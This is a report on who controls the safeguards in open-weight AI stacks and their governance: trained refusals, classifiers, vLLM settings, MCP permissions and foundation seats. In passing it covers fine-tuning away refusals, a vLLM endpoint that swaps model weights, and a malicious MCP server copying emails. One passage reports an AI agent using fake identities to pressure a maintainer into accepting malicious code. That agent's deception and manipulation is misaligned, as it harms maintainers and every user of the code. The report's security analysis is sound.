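# Who Controls Safety-Critical Components in Open-Source and Open-Weight AI Projects, and Whether Forks Can Weaken Them

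## The parts of an open AI system that safety depends on

A large language model generates text from statistical patterns it learned from very large collections of writing. It stores those patterns in billions of numbers, called weights (or parameters), and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and volunteers and companies have written a great deal of free software for running the published models, testing them and connecting them to other systems. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports almost two million models on the Hugging Face Hub, a leading website for sharing them.

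Publishing an AI system changes who controls its safety features. A company that serves a model only from its own machines can quickly change what the model refuses for every user. After publication, other people run the system, and whoever wrote a safety feature may have no say in whether it stays on. How much control anyone has depends on the kind of feature and where it is in the system.

### Open source, open weights and copies

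Anyone may use, study, change and share open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of the term, has extended the idea to AI. Its Open Source AI Definition requires developers to publish the parameters, including the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many developers publish only the weights. The Initiative objects that outsiders then cannot repeat the training or find where a bias or vulnerability entered.

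Usage is looser in practice. Linåker and colleagues count a model as open if its parameters and architecture are public under an open-source licence, with documentation. Here, an open-source AI project is one that publishes its code, and sometimes its data and weights, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. An open-weight model is any model whose weights people can download, whatever else its developer has published.

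The definition requires that users be free to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output". A refusal is an output, so a licence that forbade users to train away a model's refusals would fail the definition. Someone who removes refusals from a fully open-source model is using a freedom that the definition guarantees.

Copies of code and copies of models behave differently once people start changing them. A fork is a copy of a project's code that can be controlled and developed separately. Programmers call the original project "upstream" and those who copy, modify or build on it "downstream". A fork is easy to inspect because anyone with both versions can compare them and find, for example, that its owner has deleted the lines that check a password.

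A derivative model is a released model whose weights someone has changed. The usual methods are fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and quantising, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less hardware. These changes often don't require the original training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* notes that practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. The weights contain no readable line that corresponds to a refusal, so people have to test a derivative to find out whether it still refuses what the original refused.

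### What each safeguard prevents, and where it sits

A safety-critical component is one whose removal or failure makes harmful output, unauthorised action or compromise of the system more likely. These components have little in common technically.

Trained safeguards are behaviours in the model's weights, such as declining a request for help with a weapon. Developers add them in post-training, the stage between the first general training and release, by showing the model examples of good answers and adjusting it to match people's preferences among its answers. Every copy of the weights includes these behaviours, even one on a laptop with no other protection, but anyone who can change the weights can also change the behaviours. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report that grew out of an April 2024 workshop, notes that fine-tuning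 can make a model safer or less safe. A later section covers the evidence on how well trained safeguards survive fine-tuning.

An external safeguard is a filter, permission check or monitor that runs as separate software around the model. The most familiar kind is a content classifier, which labels the user's message or the model's draft answer, and the application blocks anything labeled unsafe. One example is Llama Guard, which Meta publishes for developers to build into their own products. It can catch a harmful answer that the main model failed to refuse, but only if the application's developer has connected it. Llama Guard is also an open model, so anyone can modify it.

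Safe loading protects against a different danger, a compromised computer. For years, developers shared weights in formats based on pickle, a Python method of saving data that can also store instructions, so opening a malicious file could run harmful code. Hugging Face, the company behind the Hub, writes in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) that it designed Safetensors as a replacement because it wanted a format that could not execute code. A Safetensors file contains a short header and raw numbers, and loading one cannot run arbitrary code, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Safetensors* page.

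The file format alone does not make a model safe to load, because a few models come with their own Python code that has to run as the model loads. vLLM is a widely used open-source program that loads a model and answers requests to it over a network. Intel's *Security* guide explains that vLLM runs such code only if the operator has switched on a setting that trusts it. This is a safety default, meaning a protective setting that applies unless a user changes it.

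Tool permissions and authentication matter once a model can act as well as write. Without tools, a model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for messages that connects AI applications with outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The AI application contains an MCP client, which sends the model's request to the server and brings back the result. The model can discover and call tools without the user asking for each one.

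Preventing a model from issuing a wrong refund therefore depends on some mixture of approval prompts and access checks, and the protocol leaves much of this to the people who build with it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification for tools says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call, but it does not mandate a particular way for users to interact with tools. In standards documents, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation and "MUST" a requirement, so an application with no approval button can still conform. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page also makes it optional to implement authorisation, the check on who may use a server.

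The July 2026 release tightened the rules for those who use authorisation. Clients must now verify which authorisation server a response came from, which closes one way of mistaking one server for another. The release also makes it easier for a server to pause during a call and ask the user to confirm. The database company Supabase gave the example of confirming queries that would delete data, in a statement published with the release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers download the project's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, so the choice between "SHOULD" and "MUST" affects many products.

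Evaluation tools are the easiest to overlook, because they block nothing. Programs such as LM Evaluation Harness and lighteval run outside the live system, where they put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers. Developers can use them to catch weakened safeguards before releasing a model. A good score applies only to the exact weights tested, so if a developer fine-tunes the model afterwards, the old result is no longer evidence about the new one. If someone loosens the scoring, a worse model passes, and users see no difference until it fails.

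### Three powers over a component

The Partnership on AI report, which GitHub helped to produce, was an early attempt to assign responsibility for these parts. It divided the work among model providers, the adapters who fine-tune models, the services that host them and the developers who build applications, and it warned that some responsibilities could end up with none of them. Its list of mitigations has no separate category for the maintainers of a serving program or a tool protocol. Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, take a wider view. They treat software and evaluation as separate areas of collaboration, alongside models, data, compute and community work. They find that a few selected participants do most of the early work on a model and that many more join after release.

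With so many hands involved, "who controls this safeguard?" can mean three things.

Control can mean the power to change the official version. In a software project, committers hold that power. Maintainers review changes to all or part of a project and usually have committer rights, though Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* warns that projects use the word "maintainer" in different ways. A lead maintainer, or a small group of them, has the final say on technical direction. In Apache Software Foundation projects, a project management committee votes on releases and appoints committers. Many large projects also belong to a foundation, a non-profit body that holds shared assets such as trademarks and sets rules for funding and governance. For an open-weight model, the official version is usually whatever its developer uploads under the model's name.

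Control can also mean who may change a particular copy. An open-source licence lets anyone change their own copy without asking permission. In vLLM's *Governance Process*, the maintainers write that they design the code "for easy forking and customization". A company that removes a check from its own fork changes what its customers get but doesn't affect the official vLLM.

The power people most often overlook is deciding which version others receive. A hosting platform uses this power when it removes a model or makes it harder to find, and a company uses it when it installs one version on every employee's machine. The original developer mostly lacks it because, as Partnership on AI observes, a developer cannot in effect shut down the systems others build with its weights once they are public. This power probably matters more than the number of modified copies. According to earlier research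 that Linåker and colleagues cite, only 1 per cent of the models on the Hub account for 99 per cent of downloads, so most altered models will reach hardly anyone, but one inside a popular product could reach millions.

A fault in vLLM shows how these powers interact. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2297* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that from version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, two files in the official code allowed a model's own Python code to run even when the operator's settings explicitly forbade it. The database rates the fault 8.8 out of 10 for severity. A correction to the official code protects only operators who install the new version.

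### A support assistant, part by part

Suppose an online shop builds an assistant to answer customers' questions and handle returns. The shop downloads gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and runs it with vLLM on its own servers. Llama Guard screens messages, and an MCP connector lets the model look up orders and issue refunds.

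| Part | Protection it provides | Who controls the official version | What the shop can switch off alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Trained refusals | OpenAI | It can run a derivative with weaker refusals, or a different model |
| vLLM server | Key check, safe-loading setting, limits on file sizes, tools off at the start | vLLM's committers; its lead maintainers decide when the core maintainers cannot agree | All of it, through settings or in its own fork |
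| Content classifier | Blocking of harmful messages and answers | Meta | All of it, by no longer sending messages to the classifier |
| MCP connector | Approval prompts, access checks | MCP's maintainers for the protocol; the connector's author for its code | Prompts in its own application and checks on servers it runs, but not checks on another firm's server |

No single company owns the server or the protocol. The PyTorch Foundation (2025) accepted vLLM as a project in May 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, that December. According to *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the maintainers keep control of technical direction. None of these bodies can turn a filter back on in the shop's servers.

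The last row shows the only firm limit on the shop. If a payment company runs the MCP server that issues refunds, and that server requires a valid login, it will reject any request without one, however the shop changes its own software. The shop can't remove this check because it doesn't control the machine that runs it.

The shop may be more likely to be exposed by a protection it never turned on than by one it deliberately removed, because some protections are off by default. vLLM's *Security* guide gives an example that is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. To save time, vLLM reuses work when two requests begin with the same text, so one customer could measure response times to work out whether another had sent a particular opening. vLLM can keep customers' requests apart with a secret value, but the shop has to supply that value with each request.

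The parts also depend on one another more than the table shows. According to the guide, vLLM's access key protects only some of the server's functions, and one of the unprotected functions can replace the model's weights. vLLM's maintainers advise operators to put another server in front that admits only approved kinds of request. If the shop relies on the key alone, an intruder who reaches the server may be able to replace the model, along with its trained refusals, without changing vLLM's code or the file that OpenAI published.

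The shop's customers have none of these powers. They get whatever combination the shop has put together, and they ordinarily can't tell from the chat window whether the classifier is running or whether the weights are still the ones OpenAI released.

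## Who can approve a change to the code

The online shop in the previous section can switch off its own safeguards, but other people write most of the software that contains them. The shop installs new versions of vLLM and of MCP's software kits as their maintainers publish them. If those maintainers weaken a check in the official code, the shop's server gets the weaker check at the next update, whether or not anyone at the shop has approved the change.

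Projects differ in who can approve a code change and who can block it. Some require three people to agree, while others require only one. At Apache, one objector can block a change indefinitely. In MCP, either of two people can block a change everyone else wants.

### From proposal to release

vLLM runs Python code bundled with a model only if the user has turned on a setting. A contributor to a similar program might find this tedious and want the setting on by default. The contributor can't edit the official code, but anyone can edit a copy and open a pull request, a page that shows the edits line by line so the maintainers can decide whether to adopt them.

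Large projects commonly then run automated checks through continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the software with the proposed edits and runs a set of tests. If one test confirms that the program refuses bundled code by default, the proposed edits will make it fail. But the contributor can edit that test in the same pull request, and a reviewer then has to notice. Failed checks also don't always stop a merge. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks, has a bot that makes exceptions for certain failures that look irrelevant. A reply in *About PyTorch CI*, a discussion on the project's forum, advises contributors to get every check passing and to avoid "any sort of forced merging".

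A maintainer reads the proposed edits and approves them, asks for changes or refuses. Someone with merge rights then adds the approved edits to the official code. Later the project gathers everything merged since the last version into a release, which most users install. The delay before release gives people a second chance to notice a changed default, provided that someone with the power to object is still looking.

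### Apache's veto

The Apache Software Foundation gives its projects a common set of voting rules. People vote +1 for yes or -1 for no, and may use fractions to show how strongly they feel. A vote of -0.9 means roughly that the voter dislikes the idea but won't block it. Projects encourage everyone to vote, but only members of the project management committee cast binding votes.

A code change that goes to a vote normally needs three +1 votes and no -1. A -1 from a qualified voter is a veto that nobody can overrule, and it blocks the change until the voter withdraws it. A veto is valid only if the voter gives a technical reason. One of the Foundation's examples of a valid reason is that the change "opens a security exposure". In the imagined case, one committee member who understands what bundled code can do could keep the setting off permanently, even if the rest of the committee disagreed.

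The Foundation's other example is that a change "negatively affects performance". Many safety checks take extra time or memory, so a member could veto a new check on that basis. A veto favours whatever the code already does, so it protects an existing safe default but doesn't help someone trying to add one to a project that began without it.

Projects can also approve a change without a formal vote. Under what Apache calls lazy consensus, a contributor announces a plan, such as committing a patch in three days, and goes ahead if nobody objects. One objection stops the plan, but someone has to read the message in time to object. Projects that require review before any commit can't use lazy consensus for code. In those projects, a +1 vote strongly implies that the voter has personally tested the patch.

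Releases follow different rules. A new version needs at least three +1 votes from committee members and more binding votes for it than against, and nobody can veto it. If four members vote for a version and one votes against because of a security flaw, the version passes. People usually cancel the vote when someone finds a serious problem, but in most cases the release manager, who runs that release, makes the final decision. A committee member who was away when the contributor changed the default can therefore no longer block the change alone at the release vote. A sensible reason for this rule is that a release normally bundles many changes, so one person who could veto it could also hold up urgent security fixes.

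A binding +1 vote on an Apache release means the voter has downloaded, verified and built the software, according to *How decisions get made*, an Apache Incubator training text for projects joining the Foundation. New projects go through this twice, once with their own committee and once with the Incubator's. These checks are good at catching a damaged or altered package, but they are less likely to catch a weaker default, since the program still builds with one.

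### PyTorch's maintainers

PyTorch requires less agreement before a change is merged. Under the rules published with version 2.1, one approval from a core or module maintainer is enough to merge an uncontroversial change. Module maintainers each look after one part of the code, and core maintainers oversee the whole. Contributors should seek a review from someone who knows the area. If they don't, an expert in that area may reverse the change later.

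Substantial changes need a public discussion before the same core and module maintainers decide on them. Any change that alters how the library behaves or breaks older programs counts as substantial, so switching on the imagined setting for everyone should qualify. But the contributor and the reviewer have to recognise the change as substantial, and a reviewer could easily approve a one-line edit to a default without that discussion.

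The core maintainers as a group can veto anything a module's maintainers decide, and they settle disputes between modules. They should explain their decisions in public. If they can't agree, the lead core maintainer decides. Three-quarters of the core maintainers can remove the lead and then elect a new one by ranked-choice vote.

This check on the lead is flawed because one passage of the rules makes the lead responsible for confirming or removing core maintainers, while another has the core maintainers decide on removals. If the first passage prevails, a lead who expected to lose a vote could remove some of the voters beforehand. The position has changed hands, though. In April 2026 PyTorch still listed Soumith Chintala as lead, with the label "BDFL" ("benevolent dictator for life"). By June, PyTorch (2026) listed Alban Desmaison and had dropped the label.

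A governance page describes who has these rights, but software enforces them, using a configuration file. An older documentation change, PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized*, made the project's merge-rules file the reference for who is a maintainer because that file "actually defines permissions". For each group of files in the project, it lists who may approve changes and which tests must pass. In the version that PyTorch's *Move merge rules to yaml* replaced, four core maintainers could approve a change to any file.

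Joining the list takes a modest amount of work. According to PyTorch, a person needs six merged contributions to the build and testing system to become a maintainer of it, at least one of them in the previous six months. They, or someone on their behalf, then open a pull request that adds their name to the merge-rules file, and existing maintainers have at least two business days to object. Because this file controls who can approve changes and is itself part of the code, anyone deciding whether a safety check is well guarded would need to know who can edit the file as well as who can edit the check.

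### MCP's two lead maintainers

The process for changing a safety rule in MCP depends on whether the rule is in the specification or in the code of one of the software development kits.

Model Context Protocol changes its specification through a written process modelled on those of the programming languages Python and Rust. Suppose someone wants the specification to say that there "MUST", rather than "SHOULD", be a human able to deny a tool call. They must write a Specification Enhancement Proposal, post it publicly, and find a sponsor among the maintainers, who works with them through drafting, review and implementation. The core and lead maintainers meet every two weeks to go through proposals, and they publish their notes and decisions. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025), the founding document for this system, also requires a working implementation before a proposal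 becomes final.

Control of a software kit's code is closer to the PyTorch arrangement. The kit's maintainers have write access and may set their own procedures, though the core maintainers can veto their decisions by majority vote. If a confirmation prompt exists only in one kit and not in the specification, that kit's maintainers control it, subject to the same veto.

The two lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who also wrote the document, and Justin Spahr-Summers. Each can veto any decision. They appoint and remove the core maintainers and have administrator access to all the project's infrastructure. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that there are six core maintainers and that the leads hold their posts for life.

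The core maintainers can't vote to remove a lead, and they can't give themselves that power on their own. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) allows only a lead to propose an amendment to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers, currently four of six, must then approve it. If a lead can't give notice of leaving, the others may determine that the lead is unable to continue serving, but this provision seems meant for illness or disappearance, not disagreement. When one lead leaves, the other chooses the successor. Soria Parra considered an open election but rejected it as slow and potentially disruptive.

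Other bodies have found ways to hold leaders to account. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which looks after most of the internet's basic protocols. Twenty active participants can, by petition, set up a randomly selected committee that can dismiss a leader by a three-quarters vote. Contributors to Kubernetes, a large open-source project for running software across many machines, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. Neither model is perfect. At the Task Force, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32 to 42 per cent of draft standards from 2010 to 2019.

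Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could decline to adopt a security measure that didn't suit their employers. Maintainers hold their posts as individuals, but each current leader works for one of the eight companies in the top membership tier of the Agentic AI Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused this power, and they acknowledge that concentrated authority may help security, because leaders can impose a stricter rule. That seems right, since getting hundreds of companies to accept a stricter login rule by consensus could take years, and two people with a veto over everything can block a bad compromise. But they can also block the stricter rule, and then the only remedy inside the project is to persuade them.

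### When a company runs the project

A company can also keep ownership of a project, as Hugging Face does with Transformers and Diffusers, its libraries for running language and image models. In *Open Source Governance Practices*, the open-source consultant Dawn Foster (2026) writes that an individual, a company or a foundation nearly always controls an open-source project's trademarks, infrastructure and other assets, and that this often affects how the project makes everyday decisions. Some companies let outsiders become maintainers and eventually leaders. Others let nobody outside the company lead or make decisions, and Foster asks them to say so in their governance documents and to stop claiming that anyone can take part.

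In the more closed kind of project, an outsider can find a flaw, report it and even write the fix, but a company employee decides whether to merge it. The outsider has no committee to appeal to, because the company has the final say.

Moving a project to a neutral body doesn't automatically end one company's control over code changes. PyTorch already belonged to the Linux Foundation when it published its version 2.1 rules, promising that no company could "buy their way into" its technical decisions. Yet on the same page, it told volunteers that they could not become committers because the process for committing code passed through Facebook's internal systems and only Facebook employees could start it. An outsider could be a maintainer and approve a change, but still needed a Facebook employee to commit it.

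The original developer normally controls a model's weights. The 14 projects that Linåker and colleagues studied ranged from centralised, company-led efforts to decentralised volunteer ones, with varying degrees of formality. That sample is too small to show how common each type is, but they cite earlier work that found most open language models follow a "develop-then-release" approach, with little collaboration before release.

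A trained refusal in an open-weight model usually doesn't appear in a pull request, so outsiders see new behaviour only after the developer has uploaded the model. Exceptions include the BigScience Workshop, which brought together more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries to build a model called BLOOM, and Marin, a newer project that develops its models through public pull requests and code review.

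Outside scrutiny is also limited after release. Linåker and colleagues review research that describes developers on the Hugging Face Hub as "nomadic", gathering around a new model and soon moving to the next one. Those who stay tend to ask for documentation or support, and few offer improvements. Unlike a long-running software project, a model page often has no regular contributors, apart from the developer, who might remember why a check exists.

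### Whether safety changes get a rule of their own

The decision rules of Apache, PyTorch and MCP do not require extra approval for changes that affect safety. All three projects treat these changes much like any others, though each gives people a place to raise concerns about them.

Apache accepts a security exposure as a reason to veto a code change. PyTorch comes closest to naming an owner for safety-critical components, since its merge rules assign parts of the code to particular people. But its June 2026 list of modules has entries for linear algebra, random numbers and Windows, and none for security or for loading model files. A change to how PyTorch opens a downloaded model goes to whoever covers that part of the code, or to the core maintainers.

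MCP's governance proposals have a section for security implications. In the proposal that created the governance system, Soria Parra filled it in with "N/A". That is hard to defend, because the proposal determines who can approve or refuse every later security fix. His succession proposal is more thoughtful. In it, he wrote that there were no direct implications but that an orderly handover keeps someone responsible for security decisions.

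Projects often have a security policy that tells people how to report a flaw to the maintainers, but reporting flaws is separate from approving changes to the code. A project can answer every report within a day and still let one ordinary reviewer approve a change that switches off a protective default.

Evidence on other projects' written rules is limited. *Governance in Practice* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely examined how projects define roles and decision rights in their own documents. The broadest evidence comes from *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), which studied GOVERNANCE.md files, where projects on the code-sharing site GitHub usually put their rules. The study began with 710 projects and compared the first and latest versions of the file, up to 2022, in 637 of them. In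 more than half of those, both versions dated from the same day, so the evidence about change over time comes mostly from the other 279.

Their software split each rule into parts. In "The technical committee must ratify the development roadmap", the role is the committee, the action is ratifying, and "must" makes the action mandatory. The software then sorted the roles into 20 categories, such as maintainers, reviewers and steering committees. Between the first version and the latest, the average number of role categories per document rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the number of action categories rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Part of the increase is because later documents are longer. When the researchers compared equal numbers of statements, the gains shrank to about 0.22 for roles and 0.23 for actions.

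They also measured how evenly the documents spread their attention, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a document's statements that concern a given role. Two roles with equal shares give a value of 1, and four give 2. The average rose from 1.775 to 1.866, roughly equivalent to going from 3.4 roles with equal shares to 3.6. As projects grow, they slowly spell out more responsibilities.

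None of the 20 categories is for security, which suggests that security roles were too uncommon to form a group of their own. Some projects may still have had a security team, since a rare role could have ended up under "oversight" or "miscellaneous". Rules about oversight bodies grew from 1.55 to 2.70 per cent of the total, but the confidence interval for the change only just excludes zero. Noori and colleagues warn that with about 20 categories to test, some apparent changes will be due to chance.

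In these documents, statements about what people can do outnumbered statements about what they can't by about 40 to 1. Volunteers may well prefer it that way, but it means the documents hardly ever contain prohibitions, such as a rule that no one may merge a change to a safety check without a second reviewer.

Some projects may put such rules elsewhere. Noori and colleagues mention CODEOWNERS, a file that can name the people responsible for particular parts of the code, and the settings of automated tests. They studied only the governance files, and they acknowledge that people often don't follow their institution's written rules.

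### How approval fails

All these procedures need someone with the time and knowledge to read the change, and projects often lack such a person. Foster reports that many maintainers are overworked and burning out, and warns that recruiting contributors adds to the load unless some of them become reviewers. PyTorch is well funded, but its June 2026 list shows only emeritus maintainers for several modules, including those for sparse tensors and fast Fourier transforms. PyTorch gives that title to people who have been inactive for long periods. The core maintainers can still approve changes to these modules, but they are unlikely to know the code as well as the people who left.

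AI coding tools have made the shortage worse, because they write code much faster than people can read it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a case in which a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. A change of that size can be dangerous even if nobody has bad intentions, because a reviewer would have to find one altered default among 19,000 lines.

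Yang and colleagues studied how 67 open-source projects and communities have responded to AI-generated contributions. They found 37 projects with explicit rules on such contributions among the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, then followed links from those to 30 more. They deliberately picked projects that already had rules, so the study doesn't measure how common such rules are. Half of the sampled repositories adopted their rules in November 2025 or later. Some projects ban AI-generated contributions. Others accept them if the contributor discloses the use of AI and takes responsibility for the result. A third group applies its existing quality standards without special rules. A few projects have gone further and suspended pull requests from outsiders, which protects reviewers' time but also turns away people who might have repaired a safety fault.

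A stolen account lets an intruder approve a change as if they were a trusted reviewer. The damage one account could do depends largely on the project's approval rules. In PyTorch, someone who took over a module maintainer's account could open a malicious pull request under another name and then approve it. At Apache, one stolen account could not approve a release alone, since three committee members have to vote for it and each is supposed to have built the software. An MCP lead's account would probably be the most dangerous to lose, because it has administrator access to everything. Strong login protection and required tests would make all of these attacks harder, but the approval rules alone would not stop the ones on PyTorch or MCP.

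Sometimes the trusted author is the attacker. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark whose publisher built up trust over 15 versions, then added hidden code that copied users' emails to an outside server. A person who publishes their own package can change it without anyone else's approval. If the shop had connected that server to its assistant, the rules of MCP itself would have made no difference.

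Attackers can also pressure the reviewer. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Requests for the same change from several apparent strangers can look like ordinary user demand, and a tired volunteer has a reason to give in. An AI agent can presumably keep up the pressure more easily than a person can.

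Whether one reviewer can block a change depends on the project. At Apache, a committee member can veto a change by giving a technical reason. In PyTorch, one maintainer's refusal doesn't by itself prevent another from approving the same change, so an attacker who fails with the first reviewer can try the next.

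## What foundations, sponsors and owners control

The people who approve changes to a project often don't own its name, its download site or the computers that run its tests. A foundation usually holds some of these assets and member companies pay for others, unless a single company owns them all. Whoever controls them can strengthen or weaken a safety check without editing the project's code.

### What a foundation holds

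The PyTorch Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, hosts vLLM, the program that runs the online shop's model. The fund's charter is part of the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, the contract that companies sign to join. Under the January 2026 version, a governing board approves the budget, elects officers and supports legal enforcement of trademarks. Most of its seats go to representatives of member companies. The charter excludes the board from technical management, so the board can't set contribution rules, choose licences or decide how people become maintainers.

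One large exception is that four-fifths of the board can remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer. The lead decides when the core maintainers can't agree, so the board could influence a technical argument by choosing who settles it. The board meets in private unless a majority votes otherwise, so contributors might learn its reasons only afterwards, if at all.

A project's name matters to safety because users rely on it to tell one version from another. The PyTorch Foundation provides "neutral trademark hosting" for its projects, meaning that it looks after each project's name on everyone's behalf. Its founding principles (PyTorch Foundation, 2022) make it responsible for seeing that people use the name and logo appropriately. If a vendor sold a copy of vLLM that runs a model's bundled code without asking, the licence would allow it, but the foundation could object if the vendor passed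 it off as the official vLLM. Control of the name can also work against safety. If vLLM's maintainers left to publish a stricter version, they would have to give it a different name, and many users would go on installing the old one.

Misuse of domains and accounts is more dangerous. Someone who controls a download site can hold back a security release or replace a package with an altered one, and a reviewer who reads every pull request wouldn't notice. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) has been moving PyTorch's download site to Cloudflare, a company that delivers files through a worldwide network of servers. That adds another firm whose systems have to be secure. In some projects, such as MCP, the lead maintainers control the domains and accounts instead of the foundation.

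Money affects safety mostly through testing. A library like PyTorch has to work on chips from several manufacturers, so its automated tests need a lot of expensive hardware. The PyTorch Foundation says the tests would not be sustainable without engineers, machines and expertise from members and partners, including Meta, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. If one of them withdrew its machines, the project might have to stop testing on that company's chips, and could then release a version without noticing that a safety check fails only on those chips. Money can also pay for protection that volunteers wouldn't get round to providing. The foundation has a working group on security, and another that keeps the tests running.

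A foundation probably has the most influence over a project's safety before it admits the project. A project applying to join the PyTorch Foundation needs a voting member of the foundation's technical advisory council as its sponsor, and the admission criteria include "security best practices". The council can, for example, refuse a project that has no way to receive vulnerability reports. After admission, the project's maintainers make the technical decisions and the foundation's board has much less leverage.

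### The eight companies at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, is another fund within the Linux Foundation, and it gives its largest sponsors more power than comparable funds give theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it in December 2025, with support from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. These eight companies have been its platinum members since the launch, and its charter allows no more than eight.

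Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The gold members share one board seat. Silver members and the non-profits and universities that join as associates have no seat on either body. TechIntelPro reports that the foundation has 190 member organisations, so the eight platinum members, about 4 per cent of the total, fill eight of the nine board seats and the whole technical committee.

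A company can't buy its own seat at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *Members* page lists platinum membership at $350,000 but marks it "Not Available". Gold membership costs $200,000 and buys only a share of one seat.

The charter also makes these arrangements hard to change. During a three-year startup period, any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto charter amendments, new rules and policies, a higher limit on platinum members and the admission of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues identify these members as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. If the three years began at the launch, they end in December 2028. Until then, any one of the three could block a conflict-of-interest rule for the technical committee, for example, even if every other member supported it.

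Bucknall and colleagues compare the foundation with two others under the Linux Foundation: the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes. Neither has a limit on platinum members or a startup veto.

| Seats | Agentic AI Foundation | PyTorch Foundation | Cloud Native Computing Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: platinum members | One each, for at most eight members | One each | One each |
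| Board: gold members | One between them | One for every three members | One for every five, up to three |
| Board: silver members | None | One for every ten, up to three | One for every ten, up to three |
| Board: others | None | One from the technical council, and one for associate members if the board agrees | The chairs of the technical committee and the users' advisory body, and two elected committers |
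| Main technical body | One for each platinum member | One for each platinum member, one for every three gold members and one for each voting project | Six chosen by the board, two by user companies, one by project maintainers and two by the committee itself |

*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, written by the board's chair (Nalley, 2026), lists 18 companies that had just joined at gold level, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Red Hat. Those 18 alone would have six seats on the board under the PyTorch Foundation's formula and three under the Cloud Native formula.

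The other two foundations, however, are less open than the table suggests. In the PyTorch Foundation, gold and silver members only nominate candidates for the board, and the existing board chooses among them. The Cloud Native board picks six of the eleven members of its technical committee. Large sponsors have the most influence in all three foundations. For safety, the more important difference is that PyTorch and Cloud Native reserve seats for people who work on the software, and Cloud Native also reserves some for companies that use it but don't sell it. At the Agentic AI Foundation, a maintainer who wants to warn the technical committee about a security problem can vote there only if a platinum member has appointed them.

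Platinum members have appointed several MCP maintainers to the technical committee. A lead maintainer is its chair and a core maintainer is co-chair. Another core maintainer represents a company on both the committee and the board.

### Whether this concentration matters

Bucknall and colleagues argue that many small choices that might each look harmless together give control of MCP to a few companies and their employees. The companies appoint the foundation's leaders, and MCP's own leaders hold their posts by invitation. The wider community cannot remove either group. The startup veto can block changes to the foundation's rules, and only the lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's rules. The charter has no policy on conflicts of interest and no equivalent of the Cloud Native charter's commitment to neutrality, which rejects "pay-to-play" decisions.

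MCP's own backers say it is becoming critical infrastructure, which would make control over it more important. Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' models or block features that would help a competitor. They argue that people who will depend on MCP have a fair claim to some say in how it is run, even if they never contribute code.

According to Model Context Protocol's (MCP) announcement at the time of its donation, projects in the foundation keep "full autonomy" over technical decisions. This seems to describe the formal rules accurately, and it means that a board of sponsors can't order the maintainers to drop a login check or to add one. The foundation has a working group on security and privacy, but Nalley explains that the working groups draw up proposals for the board and the technical committee. Even if both endorsed a stricter rule for tool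 permissions, MCP's maintainers could decline it. The projects' autonomy means less, however, when some of the same people have roles in both the foundation and the project.

The Agentic AI Foundation also invites members, including smaller ones, to chair working groups, propose new ones and nominate people to committees. Anyone can watch the technical committee's biweekly meetings, live or recorded. This is more transparency than the PyTorch Foundation's charter requires of its board, but observers can't vote to reverse a bad security decision.

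A stronger reply is that a few powerful leaders can get security fixes adopted sooner, and the history of the web gives this some support. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, had a published standard by 2000, but seventeen years later half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit the eventual change to free security certificates, browser warnings about unencrypted sites, and a US government order covering federal websites. The standard alone had not been enough, and a few highly influential organisations had to push for its adoption.

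Those organisations did not control the standard, though. The browser makers' influence came from their products. Anthropic or OpenAI could similarly have their own applications warn users about unverified MCP servers, without needing a veto over the foundation's charter.

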